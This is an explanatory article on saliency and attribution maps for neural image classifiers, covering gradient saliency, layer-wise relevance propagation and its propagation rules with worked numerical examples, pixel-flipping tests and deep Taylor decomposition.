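# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Salient Relevance maps

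## Saliency before 2015: what catches the eye and what moves the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, explains a single prediction of a neural network by dividing the network's output score backward through the layers until every part of the input has a share. A Salient Relevance map, introduced in 2017, is an LRP picture processed by a program designed to detect eye-catching regions in photographs, so that it shows whole regions instead of scattered dots. People use these pictures to check what an image-recognition system bases its output on, such as whether a network that labels a photo "boat" responds to the boat or to the water around it.

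Gradient saliency is an older alternative to both methods, and much of the argument about them concerns what it does and fails to do. The word "saliency" causes confusion because vision scientists and machine-learning researchers use it for different things.

### Classifiers, scores and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a numerical score for each class on a fixed list. The picture is an array of numbers. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and in the usual 8-bit format each lies between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). In an example from the Stanford CS231n lecture slides (2025), the picture is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, so the classifier takes in 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and returns ten class scores.

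The simplest classifier multiplies each of those 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It does this once per class, with separate weights, to get a score for each. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the scores come out right on example pictures. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds its bias and passes the result through an activation function. Image networks very commonly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of *Slice and Explain* (2026), a neuron's output is ReLU(Σ w·x + b), and a neuron is active for an image when its output is positive.

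The last layer produces a score S_c for each class c. Most classifiers then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S), where the sum runs over all classes. Explanation methods usually start from the score before the softmax, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. For example, lowering the score of "dog" raises the probability of "cat". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to represent a class. They also tried using the probability, but the resulting images were poor.

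An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each input pixel a number for its contribution to one prediction. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define it as having the same shape as the input, so the map for a photo is an image of the same size, and the map for a text is one score per word. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, and methods differ on this.

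### Saliency as conspicuousness

The older meaning of saliency comes from the study of vision. Koch and Ullman (1984), in *Selecting One Among the Many*, proposed that the early visual system keeps several maps of a scene, for features such as colour, orientation and movement, and that one further map, which they named the saliency map, combines them into a single measure of how conspicuous each location is. A location is conspicuous if it differs from its surroundings, so a red blob stands out among green blobs but not among other red ones. A "winner-take-all" network selects the most conspicuous location for closer processing. In the journal version, *Shifts in selective visual attention* (1985), inhibiting the selected location moves the focus to the next most conspicuous one.

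Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, built a working program along these lines. It makes copies of the image at nine scales, from sharp to very coarse, and takes the difference between a fine copy (the centre) and a coarse one (the surround). This cancels uniform areas and leaves local contrast. The program produces 42 feature maps this way, 6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation. Before adding them up, it strengthens any map with a few strong peaks and weakens any map with many similar ones, because a peak with many equals is not conspicuous. In one of their photographs, the first location the program selects is an orange telephone box, almost entirely because of the colour maps.

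This procedure uses no class labels. The map depends only on the image, not on how a classifier labels it. The map is judged against human viewers, which is a loose standard. Itti and colleagues conceded that real photographs have no objective reference and that observers may disagree about which locations are the most salient. The region detector inside the Salient Relevance map belongs to this tradition.

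### Saliency as a derivative

Simonyan and colleagues also used the word "saliency", but for something that depends on both the image and a classifier. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a chosen class. They started with a linear classifier, S_c = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of numbers, and used the magnitude of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function, its first-order Taylor expansion. The weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c with respect to each input value at that image, which together make up the gradient.

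Simonyan and colleagues compute a saliency map by feeding an image through the network, choosing a class, and running one backward pass from that class's score to the pixels. The backward pass uses the same chain-rule calculation as training, but continues down to the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged. This gives each pixel three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives of −0.4 for red and 0.1 and 0.2 for the other channels gets the value 0.4, so the map doesn't show that more red would have lowered the score. They applied the method to a network with 1,000 classes that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs, averaging the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010.

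A large derivative marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score a lot, so it describes how the network scores images very close to the one at hand. But someone who asks why the network gave this particular image a score of 1.3 usually wants the 1.3 divided among the pixels that produced it.

The answers can differ greatly even for a function with two inputs, such as f = 3·x1 + 0.1·x2 at the point x = (0.1, 10), where f = 1.3.

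| Input | Value | Gradient | Contribution (value × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| x2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

x1 ranks first by gradient, with a gradient thirty times larger than that of x2, but x2 ranks first by contribution because it supplies about 77% of the score. Both rankings are correct. Adding 0.01 to x1 raises the score by 0.03, while adding 0.01 to x2 raises it by only 0.001. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 0.3, while setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1.0.

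So even the linear case, which Simonyan and colleagues used as their motivation, does not show that the weights alone are the right measure. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, argued for the product of value and weight. They reasoned that if an input measures how strongly a feature is present, it should count as relevant only when the feature is present and the classifier reacts to it. In their example, a photo of a scooter, the empty street gets high gradient values. They explained the high values by saying that motorbike-like shapes drawn on the street would raise the scooter score. This explanation is plausible but loose, because drawing a motorbike is a large change and a derivative is reliable only for very small ones.

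### Gradient × input and its hidden zero

The last column of the table is gradient × input, which is the signed derivative of the score with respect to a pixel, multiplied by the pixel's value. For a linear function without a bias, these products add up exactly to the score. The same is true of a ReLU network without biases, because doubling its input doubles every layer's output, and the products always sum to the output for functions of this kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, write that the products add up to the score only when the function is linear, which is slightly too strict. Ordinary networks have biases, so the sum generally differs from the score.

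The method also uses zero as a built-in reference point. Suppose that, in routine preprocessing, an engineer stores x2 as x2′, its difference from 10. The function becomes 3·x1 + 0.1·x2′ + 1. The score is still 1.3 and the gradient is still (3, 0.1), but x2′ is now 0, and its contribution has moved into the constant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) described the same problem for images in *SmoothGrad*. If black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. They also warned that multiplying by the image makes maps look crisper merely because an edge in the photo can reappear in the map even when the gradient has no edge there.

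How much the two kinds of map differ in practice depends on the model. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, and compared explanations across 500 points. The correlation between plain gradients and the family of methods that includes gradient × input lay between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring signs raised it to at most 0.35. These figures do not carry over to images, because the system has only three variables rather than 3,072, but they show that the reversal in the table is more than a contrived case.

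### Why gradient maps look noisy

A gradient saliency map of a real photograph tends to look speckled, with the speckle somewhat denser around the object. This is partly due to saturation. For example, the output of the tiny ReLU network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output of 1 is due entirely to x, yet the derivative is 0, and so is gradient × input. In an image classifier, a strongly present feature may likewise receive almost no saliency. Important pixels can therefore be dark, leaving weaker, more scattered ones to dominate the map, but saturation does not explain why neighbouring pixels differ so erratically.

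ReLU passes the derivative through an active neuron unchanged and blocks it at an inactive one. The gradient at a given image is therefore a sum over all the paths through active neurons, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When a slight change to the image switches some neurons on or off, the gradient jumps. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel of one photo while adding random noise too faint for a person to notice. The derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly, even though the network classified every version of the photo correctly.

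Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how this grows with depth. They assumed that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer and that any two inputs share a quarter. Half the neurons active for one input are therefore inactive for the other, so the overlap between their active paths halves at each layer. The correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, and is about 0.001 after ten layers. In an experiment with a single input variable and 200 neurons per layer, the gradient of a 24-layer network, plotted against the input, closely resembled white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step.

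This result is often a reader's first explanation for speckled maps, but it has limits here. The analysis holds for networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. It also concerns gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle consists of differences between values at neighbouring pixels of one input.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied the speckle more directly in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a smoothed ReLU to a nearly exact one, and measured how fine-grained the gradient maps were. Over ten random starts on each of several image collections, the maps became finer-grained on average as the activation approached true ReLU. They think the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail,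 sometimes on individual pixels. Smilkov and colleagues had leaned toward calling it "essentially meaningless local variations", though they allowed that the maps might be accurate. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. The activation experiment seems to show that the grain comes from the function the network has learned, but not that every bright speck marks a pixel the prediction needed.

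### Faithfulness and plausibility

*SmoothGrad* produces a visibly cleaner map by making around 50 copies of the image, adding random noise of 10–20% of the pixel range to each, and averaging their gradient maps. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, not of the model that made the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy an explanation gap.

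Whether the cleaner map is an improvement depends on whether the standard is faithfulness, which is how well a map agrees with what the network relied on, or plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a person expects to matter. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images for visual coherence, by which they meant highlights on the object and none on the background. They explained that they chose this test because no ground truth existed to measure against. It tests plausibility, since a faithful map would have failed it if the network had been using the background. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about expert judgement in the earth sciences, where an explanation can match a scientist's prior understanding and still misdescribe the model.

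A numerical score does not by itself solve this problem. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs and got a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained for the task. That is impressive for a network trained only on image labels. But scoring well in the contest requires boxes that enclose the whole object, and a classifier may need only part of it. Simonyan and colleagues knew this, so they took the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and used a colour-segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. The shape of the filled-in area comes from the colours of the photo and adds no information about what the classifier used.

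## 2015: dividing the prediction backward through the layers

The score of a linear classifier is easy to divide among the pixels, because each pixel adds its value times its weight. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Bach, Binder and colleagues instead divided the score one layer at a time in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The arithmetic within one layer is nearly linear, since a neuron adds up one term per input before applying its activation function. They called the share of the score that a neuron or pixel receives its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it.

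LRP works on a trained network without retraining it. It records every neuron's output during one forward pass, then distributes the relevance in one backward pass. It does not need images in which a person has outlined the object.

### Conservation and its limits

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a constraint and left the exact formula open. The constraint, conservation, is that the relevances of every layer add up to the output score:

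f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l+1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels)

Many divisions satisfy this equation, and some are misleading. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample with a linear classifier, f = b + Σ t_d, where t_d is the term that input d adds and b is the bias. Suppose the score is divided in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign, so that R_d = f · |t_d| / Σ|t|. If the terms are 6 and −1 and the bias is zero, the score is 5 and the inputs get 4.29 and 0.71. These add up to 5, so conservation holds. But the input that lowered the score now looks like evidence for the class, because this rule gives every input's relevance the same sign as the score. Bach and colleagues preferred R_d = t_d + b/V, where V is the number of inputs. Here it gives 6 and −1, which also add up to 5.

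A map can therefore pass the conservation check and still misdescribe the classifier. In their 2016 summary of LRP, Samek and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition must also meet other criteria, such as a sensible ratio of positive to negative scores. *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016), which accompanied free software for the method, described LRP as "a principle which permits multiple solutions". The label "LRP" alone therefore doesn't fully specify how a heatmap was produced, because the result depends on the propagation rule, the formula for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs.

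### LRP-0 on a small network

Bach and colleagues enforced conservation at each neuron. A neuron sends each of its inputs a portion of its relevance, which they called a message, and these messages add up to the neuron's relevance. The relevance of a neuron in the layer below is the sum of the messages it receives, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

To write the simplest rule, let z_ij = x_i·w_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, meaning the output of i times the weight between them. Let z_j = Σ z_ij + b_j be the whole sum that neuron j computes before its activation function. The rule now known as LRP-0 is:

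R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, and then R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

An input that supplied a third of a neuron's sum receives a third of its relevance. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show the calculation. The inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the forward pass goes as follows:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 1
- f = 2·h1 − h2 = 5

The backward pass starts by setting the output's relevance to its score, 5. With several classes, this would be the score of the class to explain. h1 contributes 6 to the output and h2 contributes −1, so h1 gets a relevance of (6/5)·5 = 6 and h2 gets (−1/5)·5 = −1.

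Next, h1 divides its relevance of 6 between its inputs. They contributed 1 and 2 to a sum of 3, so x1 receives 2 and x2 receives 4. The inputs of h2 contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1, so its relevance of −1 is divided into −2 for x1 and +1 for x2. The +1 is positive because x2 reduced h2, and h2 was reducing the score. Adding up the messages gives x1 a relevance of 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 a relevance of 4 + 1 = 5, which sum to the original 5.

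The relevance of x1 is zero because x1 raised the score by one route and lowered it equally by another. The score still depends on x1, since setting x1 to zero would switch h2 off, reduce h1 to 2 and lower the score from 5 to 4.

Gradient × input gives the same answer. The derivative of f is 0 with respect to x1 and 2.5 with respect to x2, and multiplying by the input values gives (0, 5). *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that LRP-0 and gradient × input agree on every network made of ReLU and max-pooling units. On such networks, LRP-0 is another way to compute the older gradient × input map, so it also assigns no relevance to a pixel stored as 0. LRP gives a different map there only when it uses other rules.

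### What biases absorb

A bias is part of a neuron's sum but belongs to no input. Under LRP-0 the messages from neuron j therefore add up to

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

If the inputs contribute 1 and 2 and the bias is 1, the sum is 4, and a quarter of the relevance stays with the bias. With a bias of −1, the sum is 2, and the inputs receive one and a half times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues wrote that a bias can absorb or inject relevance, and suggested spreading the bias's share over the inputs if exact conservation matters. A later chapter by Samek, Arras and other members of the same group, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treats the bias as another input with a constant value of 1, which keeps its share of the relevance.

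Dividing the score backward does not by itself solve the saturation problem, because biases can receive the entire score. In the earlier example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LRP-0 assigns the whole score to the constant and, like gradient × input, assigns nothing to x.

### LRP-ε and near-cancellation

The fraction z_ij / z_j becomes very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and the inputs get 100 times and −99 times the neuron's relevance. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues introduced a stabilizer, ε:

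R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j if z_j ≥ 0, and z_ij / (z_j − ε) · R_j if z_j < 0

The change of sign means ε always moves the denominator away from zero. Compared with LRP-0, the rule multiplies each message by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), so a neuron passes on nearly all its relevance when its sum is large and little when its sum is small. The stabilizer absorbs the rest, which is nearly all the relevance if ε is very large.

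With ε = 1 in the small network, the output passes on 5/6 of its relevance, h1 passes on 3/4 and h2 passes on 1/2.

| | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 6 | 5 |
| h2 | −1 | −0.83 |
| x1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1.25 − 0.83 = 0.42 |
| x2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.5 + 0.42 = 2.92 |
| Sum over inputs | 5 | 3.33 |

The stabilizer ε absorbs about 1.67 of the score, a third of it. It also weakens h2 more than h1, so the messages to x1 no longer cancel and x1 ends up with positive relevance. An ε of 1 is large for sums this small, and I chose it only to make the effect visible.

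It is less clear how far small denominators explain poor LRP-0 maps. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, consider small denominators the main problem. They trained a small network to 91% validation accuracy on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds, and found the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest unconvincing. They were also disappointed by LRP-0's maps for VGG16, a widely used 16-layer image network.

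But in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron with a tiny sum also has a tiny output, so it receives correspondingly little relevance from above, which cancels the effect of the small denominator. Nyiri and Gibaru's formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the cancellation can fail when a neuron has a large output although its inputs add up to almost nothing. It can also fail if the layer above uses another rule. Samek, Arras and colleagues instead attribute the noise to LRP-0 closely following the gradient, which exposes it to the same shattering in deep networks. This seems the better explanation for LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator.

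### LRP-αβ and neurons without negative inputs

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that avoids near-cancellation without absorbing relevance in a stabilizer. It handles positive and negative contributions separately. If z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, including the bias if it is positive, and z_j⁻ is the corresponding negative sum, then

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

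Samek and colleagues used this form in 2016. The 2015 paper has a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, so its setting of α = 2 and β = −1 is the same as α = 2 and β = 1 here. With that setting, a neuron sends twice its relevance to the inputs that raised its sum and the negative of its relevance to the inputs that lowered it. The two parts add up to the original amount, apart from the share assigned to the biases. The choice of β thus controls how much negative relevance each neuron creates. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part, and for inputs that are never negative this is the LRP-z+ rule.

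The balance depends on each neuron receiving both positive and negative contributions. In the small network, α = 2 and β = 1 give h1 a relevance of 10 and h2 a relevance of −5. Both inputs of h1 contribute positively, so h1 sends back 2 × 10 = 20 with no negative part to offset it. The input relevances are then −3.33 and 18.33, which sum to 15, three times the score.

Gibaru and Nyiri state that, in general, the rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has contributions of both signs. They propose using only the positive part, with α = 1, at any neuron without negative contributions. The inputs then get −6.67 and 11.67, which add up to 5, so relevance is conserved again. But x1 now looks like strong evidence against the class, even though removing it would lower the score. A neuron with hundreds of inputs will rarely lack negative contributions, so the loss of conservation is probably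 much milder in large networks than in this one.

All these rules are still used. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP-ε has worked well for language, while LRP-αβ and a later rule, LRP-γ, suit the convolutional layers of image networks better. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

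### Activation functions and max-pooling

The three formulas use the contributions to a neuron's sum and the relevance the neuron has already received, and none contains a derivative. The activation function affects the result only through the neuron's output, which helps determine how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above. The formulas then divide that relevance among the inputs in the same way for any activation function.

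The function may therefore have corners or jumps. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 whenever its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient saliency passes no signal back through the neuron. LRP-0 still works. If the inputs contributed 3 and 1 to the sum, they get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. Bach and colleagues used ReLU and the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and they relied on both functions being zero at zero and never decreasing as the sum grows. This makes a contribution to the sum a reasonable stand-in for a contribution to the output.

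Max-pooling needs a separate argument because a max-pooling unit passes on only the largest output from a small group of neighbouring neurons, so there is no weighted sum to divide. Bach and colleagues treated it as the limit of a generalized mean, (Σ x^p / n)^(1/p), which is the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Each input's share of the relevance is then x_i^p / Σ x^p. For outputs of 2 and 4, the larger gets two thirds of the relevance at p = 1, four fifths at p = 2 and about 99.9% at p = 10. In the limit, the largest output gets all of it. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that a relevance map can therefore change abruptly when a slight change to the image gives a different neuron the largest output.

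Some layers do not fit even this scheme. For local renormalization, where a neuron's output depends on its neighbours in a more complicated way, Bach and colleagues used a Taylor approximation. They also described a Taylor method for whole classifiers. Unlike LRP, this method needs a second image, x0, that is close to the original and has a score of exactly zero. Each pixel receives the derivative at x0 times its difference from x0. Finding a useful x0 is hard, because the nearest one may look identical to the original photo and explain nothing.

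### Polygons, photographs and visual words

The paper tested the idea on two kinds of classifier. One was the "bag of words" model, which many image systems still used in 2015. It describes small patches of an image numerically, matches each patch to a vocabulary of typical patches called visual words, and adds up the matches into one list for the whole image. Another program then computes the class score from that list. Bach and colleagues worked backward through these steps, dividing the score among the visual words, then among the patches that matched each word, and finally dividing each patch's relevance equally among its pixels.

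Their artificial test used tiles of 102 × 102 pixels. A tile was positive if it contained at least one polygon and negative if it was empty or contained only circles. To explain a larger picture, they cut it into overlapping tiles, made a map for each and averaged the maps. They used the Taylor method for the last step of the classifier and LRP for the rest. Areas near polygons came out positive, areas near circles weakly negative, and empty areas close to zero.

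This result is more informative than most others because the experimenters had made the labels and knew that only polygons made a tile positive. The map located the polygon within a tile even though the training data never included its position. The resolution was coarse because some patches were 36 pixels wide and their relevance spilled over the edges of the shapes. The patch-matching step was discontinuous, so the example supports the claim that LRP does not require smooth functions.

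The second test used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a public image-recognition contest, with a separate classifier for each kind of object. The score split exactly into terms for individual visual words, so the Taylor method was unnecessary. Bach and colleagues showed a few maps each for buses, people, aeroplanes and cats. The person classifier responded to hands and to faces below the hairline. In a picture of a woman turning away from the camera, her hair received little relevance. The cat classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture. The tails of aeroplanes consistently received negative relevance, while blue sky seemed to count in favour of an aeroplane.

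Findings such as the plaster and the aeroplane tails are hard to dismiss as users seeing what they expected, since nobody would have marked those regions as relevant by hand. But they are still interpretations of selected pictures. Bach and colleagues did not paint over the plaster or remove a tail to test whether the score changed as the map implied.

### Handwritten digits

The neural-network experiments began with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The first network had two hidden layers of 400 tanh neurons and classified 98.25% of the test images correctly. Bach and colleagues applied LRP-0 to the scores before the softmax and explained the scores that the same image received for different classes. When they explained the score for 6 on an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, because a 6 has ink there too. The negative relevance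 of the arc at the top outweighed it, consistent with the network's negative score for 6.

They compared such maps with the training images by calculating, for each pixel, the share of all ink there that came from digits of a given class. Even when a map explained a wrong class, relevance was often high where the digit overlapped the usual ink of that class. They showed this agreement in pictures and gave no summary number for the whole test set.

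Bach and colleagues also used larger networks, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, to test whether empty space can count as evidence. They trained them on digits shifted by up to four pixels, with added noise, so that the networks had to learn shapes instead of fixed positions. They also coded black as 1 and white as −1, since blank pixels could not have received relevance if white had been 0. With this coding, the gap at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for "4" and against "9", whose loop closes there, and the blank area on the left of a 3 was evidence against "8". The maps looked similar for ReLU and tanh networks and for different lengths of training, although a briefly trained ReLU network, with about 97.0% accuracy instead of 99.2%, spread its relevance over wider areas.

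The localization contest had scored gradient saliency maps against outlines of the object. The blank pixels were a reason for Bach and colleagues not to score their own maps this way.

Instead they introduced pixel flipping, an early perturbation test. They ranked a digit's pixels by relevance, reversed the sign of the top ones so that black and white swapped, and recorded how the prediction changed. They used the ReLU network that had been trained longer and, for the main examples, about a thousand test images each of the digits 3 and 4.

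Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the prediction for the correct digit fall quickly, while flipping those with relevance near zero made it fall much more slowly. The average over all ten digits showed the same difference. Flipping only the highest-ranked blank pixels of a 3 also had a fast effect and turned the digit into an 8, which confirms that the blank area on the left mattered to the network.

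In another version, they explained the network's score for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against that class. After a certain number of flips, the network classified some 3s as 8s. The 4s only moved somewhat closer to being classified as 9s, and the altered images looked like a noisy blob on top of a line.

Pixel flipping is the paper's best evidence of faithfulness because it measures the network's response rather than a viewer's impression. Bach and colleagues admitted that digits are a slightly favourable test for their method, because networks learn them well and probably in a way that resembles human reading. The flip also suits LRP-0. In a linear classifier, reversing a pixel's sign lowers the score by exactly twice its LRP-0 relevance, so LRP-0 would give the best possible ranking. That guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which are not linear, but a different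 alteration could still have produced a different result. The paper also compared the results only with flipping pixels of near-zero relevance and random pixels, so the test shows that the ranking carries real information about the network, but not that LRP ranks pixels better than gradient saliency.

### A pretrained network for photographs

In the last experiment, Bach and colleagues used a pretrained network that came with Caffe, a free software package, and recognized the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet contest. They made maps with three settings: LRP-ε with ε = 0.01, LRP-ε with ε = 100, and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1.

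Many of the highlights were what a person would expect, such as a rooster's comb, the red spots of a black widow spider and the rim and handle of an espresso cup. The spider's head also scored highly, in this and other pictures of black widows, which surprised the researchers because people hardly notice it. For a tabby cat, relevance fell on the fur and on a road surface with similar colour and texture. Two pictures of toilet paper gave unhelpful maps, and the network's score for the class was low in both.

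Bach and colleagues used a photo of a table lamp in front of patterned wallpaper to argue that LRP does not simply trace edges. The wallpaper received little relevance despite its many strong edges. This rules out pure edge detection for that image, but not a general tendency to favour edges.

The three settings produced visibly different maps of the same prediction. With ε = 0.01 the maps had the finest grain and the most negative relevance, while ε = 100 made them coarser and more positive. Bach and colleagues suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, which a large ε suppresses, as it did h2 in the small network. They checked this explanation on only a few images and did not present it as a general law. The αβ maps were mostly positive because α = 2 and β = 1 fix the ratio of negative to positive messages at 1 to 2.

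The paper contains no measurement of which of these maps is the most faithful. Bach and colleagues tested only LRP-0 with pixel flipping, and only on digits. They noted that photographs would need a different way to erase a pixel, because a grey patch hides a flower but not a grey road. Most of their evidence, especially for photographs, comes from looking at a few examples. They wrote that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap "beyond simple visual assessment". They also left open whether there was any mathematical reason to divide relevance in proportion to activation times weight.

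## 2016 to 2026: choosing and justifying the propagation rules

Bach and colleagues proposed several propagation rules in 2015 but gave no mathematical reason to prefer one. The choice became more pressing in 2016, when other researchers proved that in ReLU networks, which most people were using, the simplest rule (LRP-0) gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

### LRP-0 and gradient × input

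The proof, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) gave in *Not Just A Black Box*, needs only a little algebra. Take a path from input i through a hidden neuron j to the output k. LRP-0 divides by the neuron's whole sum, including the bias, and for an active ReLU neuron this sum equals the neuron's output, a. The relevance that reaches input i along this path is therefore

(x_i·w_ij / a_j) · (a_j·w_jk / a_k) · R_k

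The two a_j cancel. R_k starts as the score a_k, so these cancel too, leaving x_i·w_ij·w_jk, the input times the weights on the path. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the same weight products over all paths, so the relevance summed over all paths is gradient × input. Inactive neurons block both relevance and gradient, and max-pooling units send both to the largest input.

In the small network with x = (1, 2), both methods therefore give x1 nothing and x2 the whole score of 5.

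LRP-0 equals gradient × input only if the activation functions are piecewise linear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) worked out formal conditions under which four attribution methods coincide or approximate each other. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) summarises one of their results as covering every activation function that is zero at zero, but this is too broad for gradient × input. For example, a single tanh neuron with weight 1 and input 2 outputs 0.96. LRP-0 assigns all 0.96 to the input, while gradient × input assigns only 0.14 because tanh is nearly flat at 2.

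On ReLU networks, LRP-ε is also close to gradient × input, and *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes it as a slight modification of that method. The stabilizer weakens paths through neurons with small sums. On a ReLU network, therefore, only a rule other than LRP-0 can have any advantage over plain gradient × input.

Shrikumar and colleagues thought both methods were inadequate. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, using sequences with only one of them as the negative class. In the sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA, although the network needed both patterns. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each neuron's output with its output for a reference input. LRP-0 would also have missed GATA, because the network's activation functions were piecewise linear.

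### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive propagation rules instead of choosing them by trial and error. They started from the 2015 Taylor method, which searches for a root point, their term for an input with a score of zero. They did a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron because a neuron is a much simpler function than an entire classifier.

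Suppose that a neuron's relevance equals its output, R_j = max(0, Σ x_i·w_ij + b_j). This is exactly true in a network with one hidden layer whose outputs simply add up to the score. Now start from the actual inputs and move in some direction v until R_j reaches zero. The Taylor formula gives each input its derivative, w_ij, times the distance it moved. R_j falls in a straight line along the way, so the result is

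R_i←j = (v_i·w_ij / Σ v·w) · R_j

Each search direction thus produces a propagation rule. The table shows three of these rules for the neuron h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2), which outputs 1 at the point (1, 2).

| Direction of search | Root point | Rule | Relevance of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs toward zero | (0, 0) | LRP-0 | 2, −1 |
| Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | LRP-z+ | 1, 0 |
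| Steepest descent | (0.53, 2.12) | w² rule | 0.94, 0.06 |

The general form of LRP-z+ is R_i←j = (z_ij⁺ / Σ z⁺) · R_j, where z_ij⁺ is the contribution of input i if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rule suits hidden layers because ReLU outputs are never negative, so shrinking them toward zero keeps them within their possible range.

Pixels need their own rule because preprocessing often makes some of them negative. Montavon and colleagues used the fact that pixel values have a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value u. Their search lowers inputs with positive weights toward l and raises inputs with negative weights toward u. This gives the zB rule, which shares relevance in proportion to

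(x_i − l)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − u)·w_ij⁻

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Both terms are at least zero. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −0.5 contributes (0 − 1)·(−0.5) = 0.5, whereas LRP-0 would give it nothing. The two differences stay the same if an engineer stores black as −0.5 and shifts every other value to match. The rule thus avoids the hidden zero of gradient × input, at least when the bias takes no share of the relevance.

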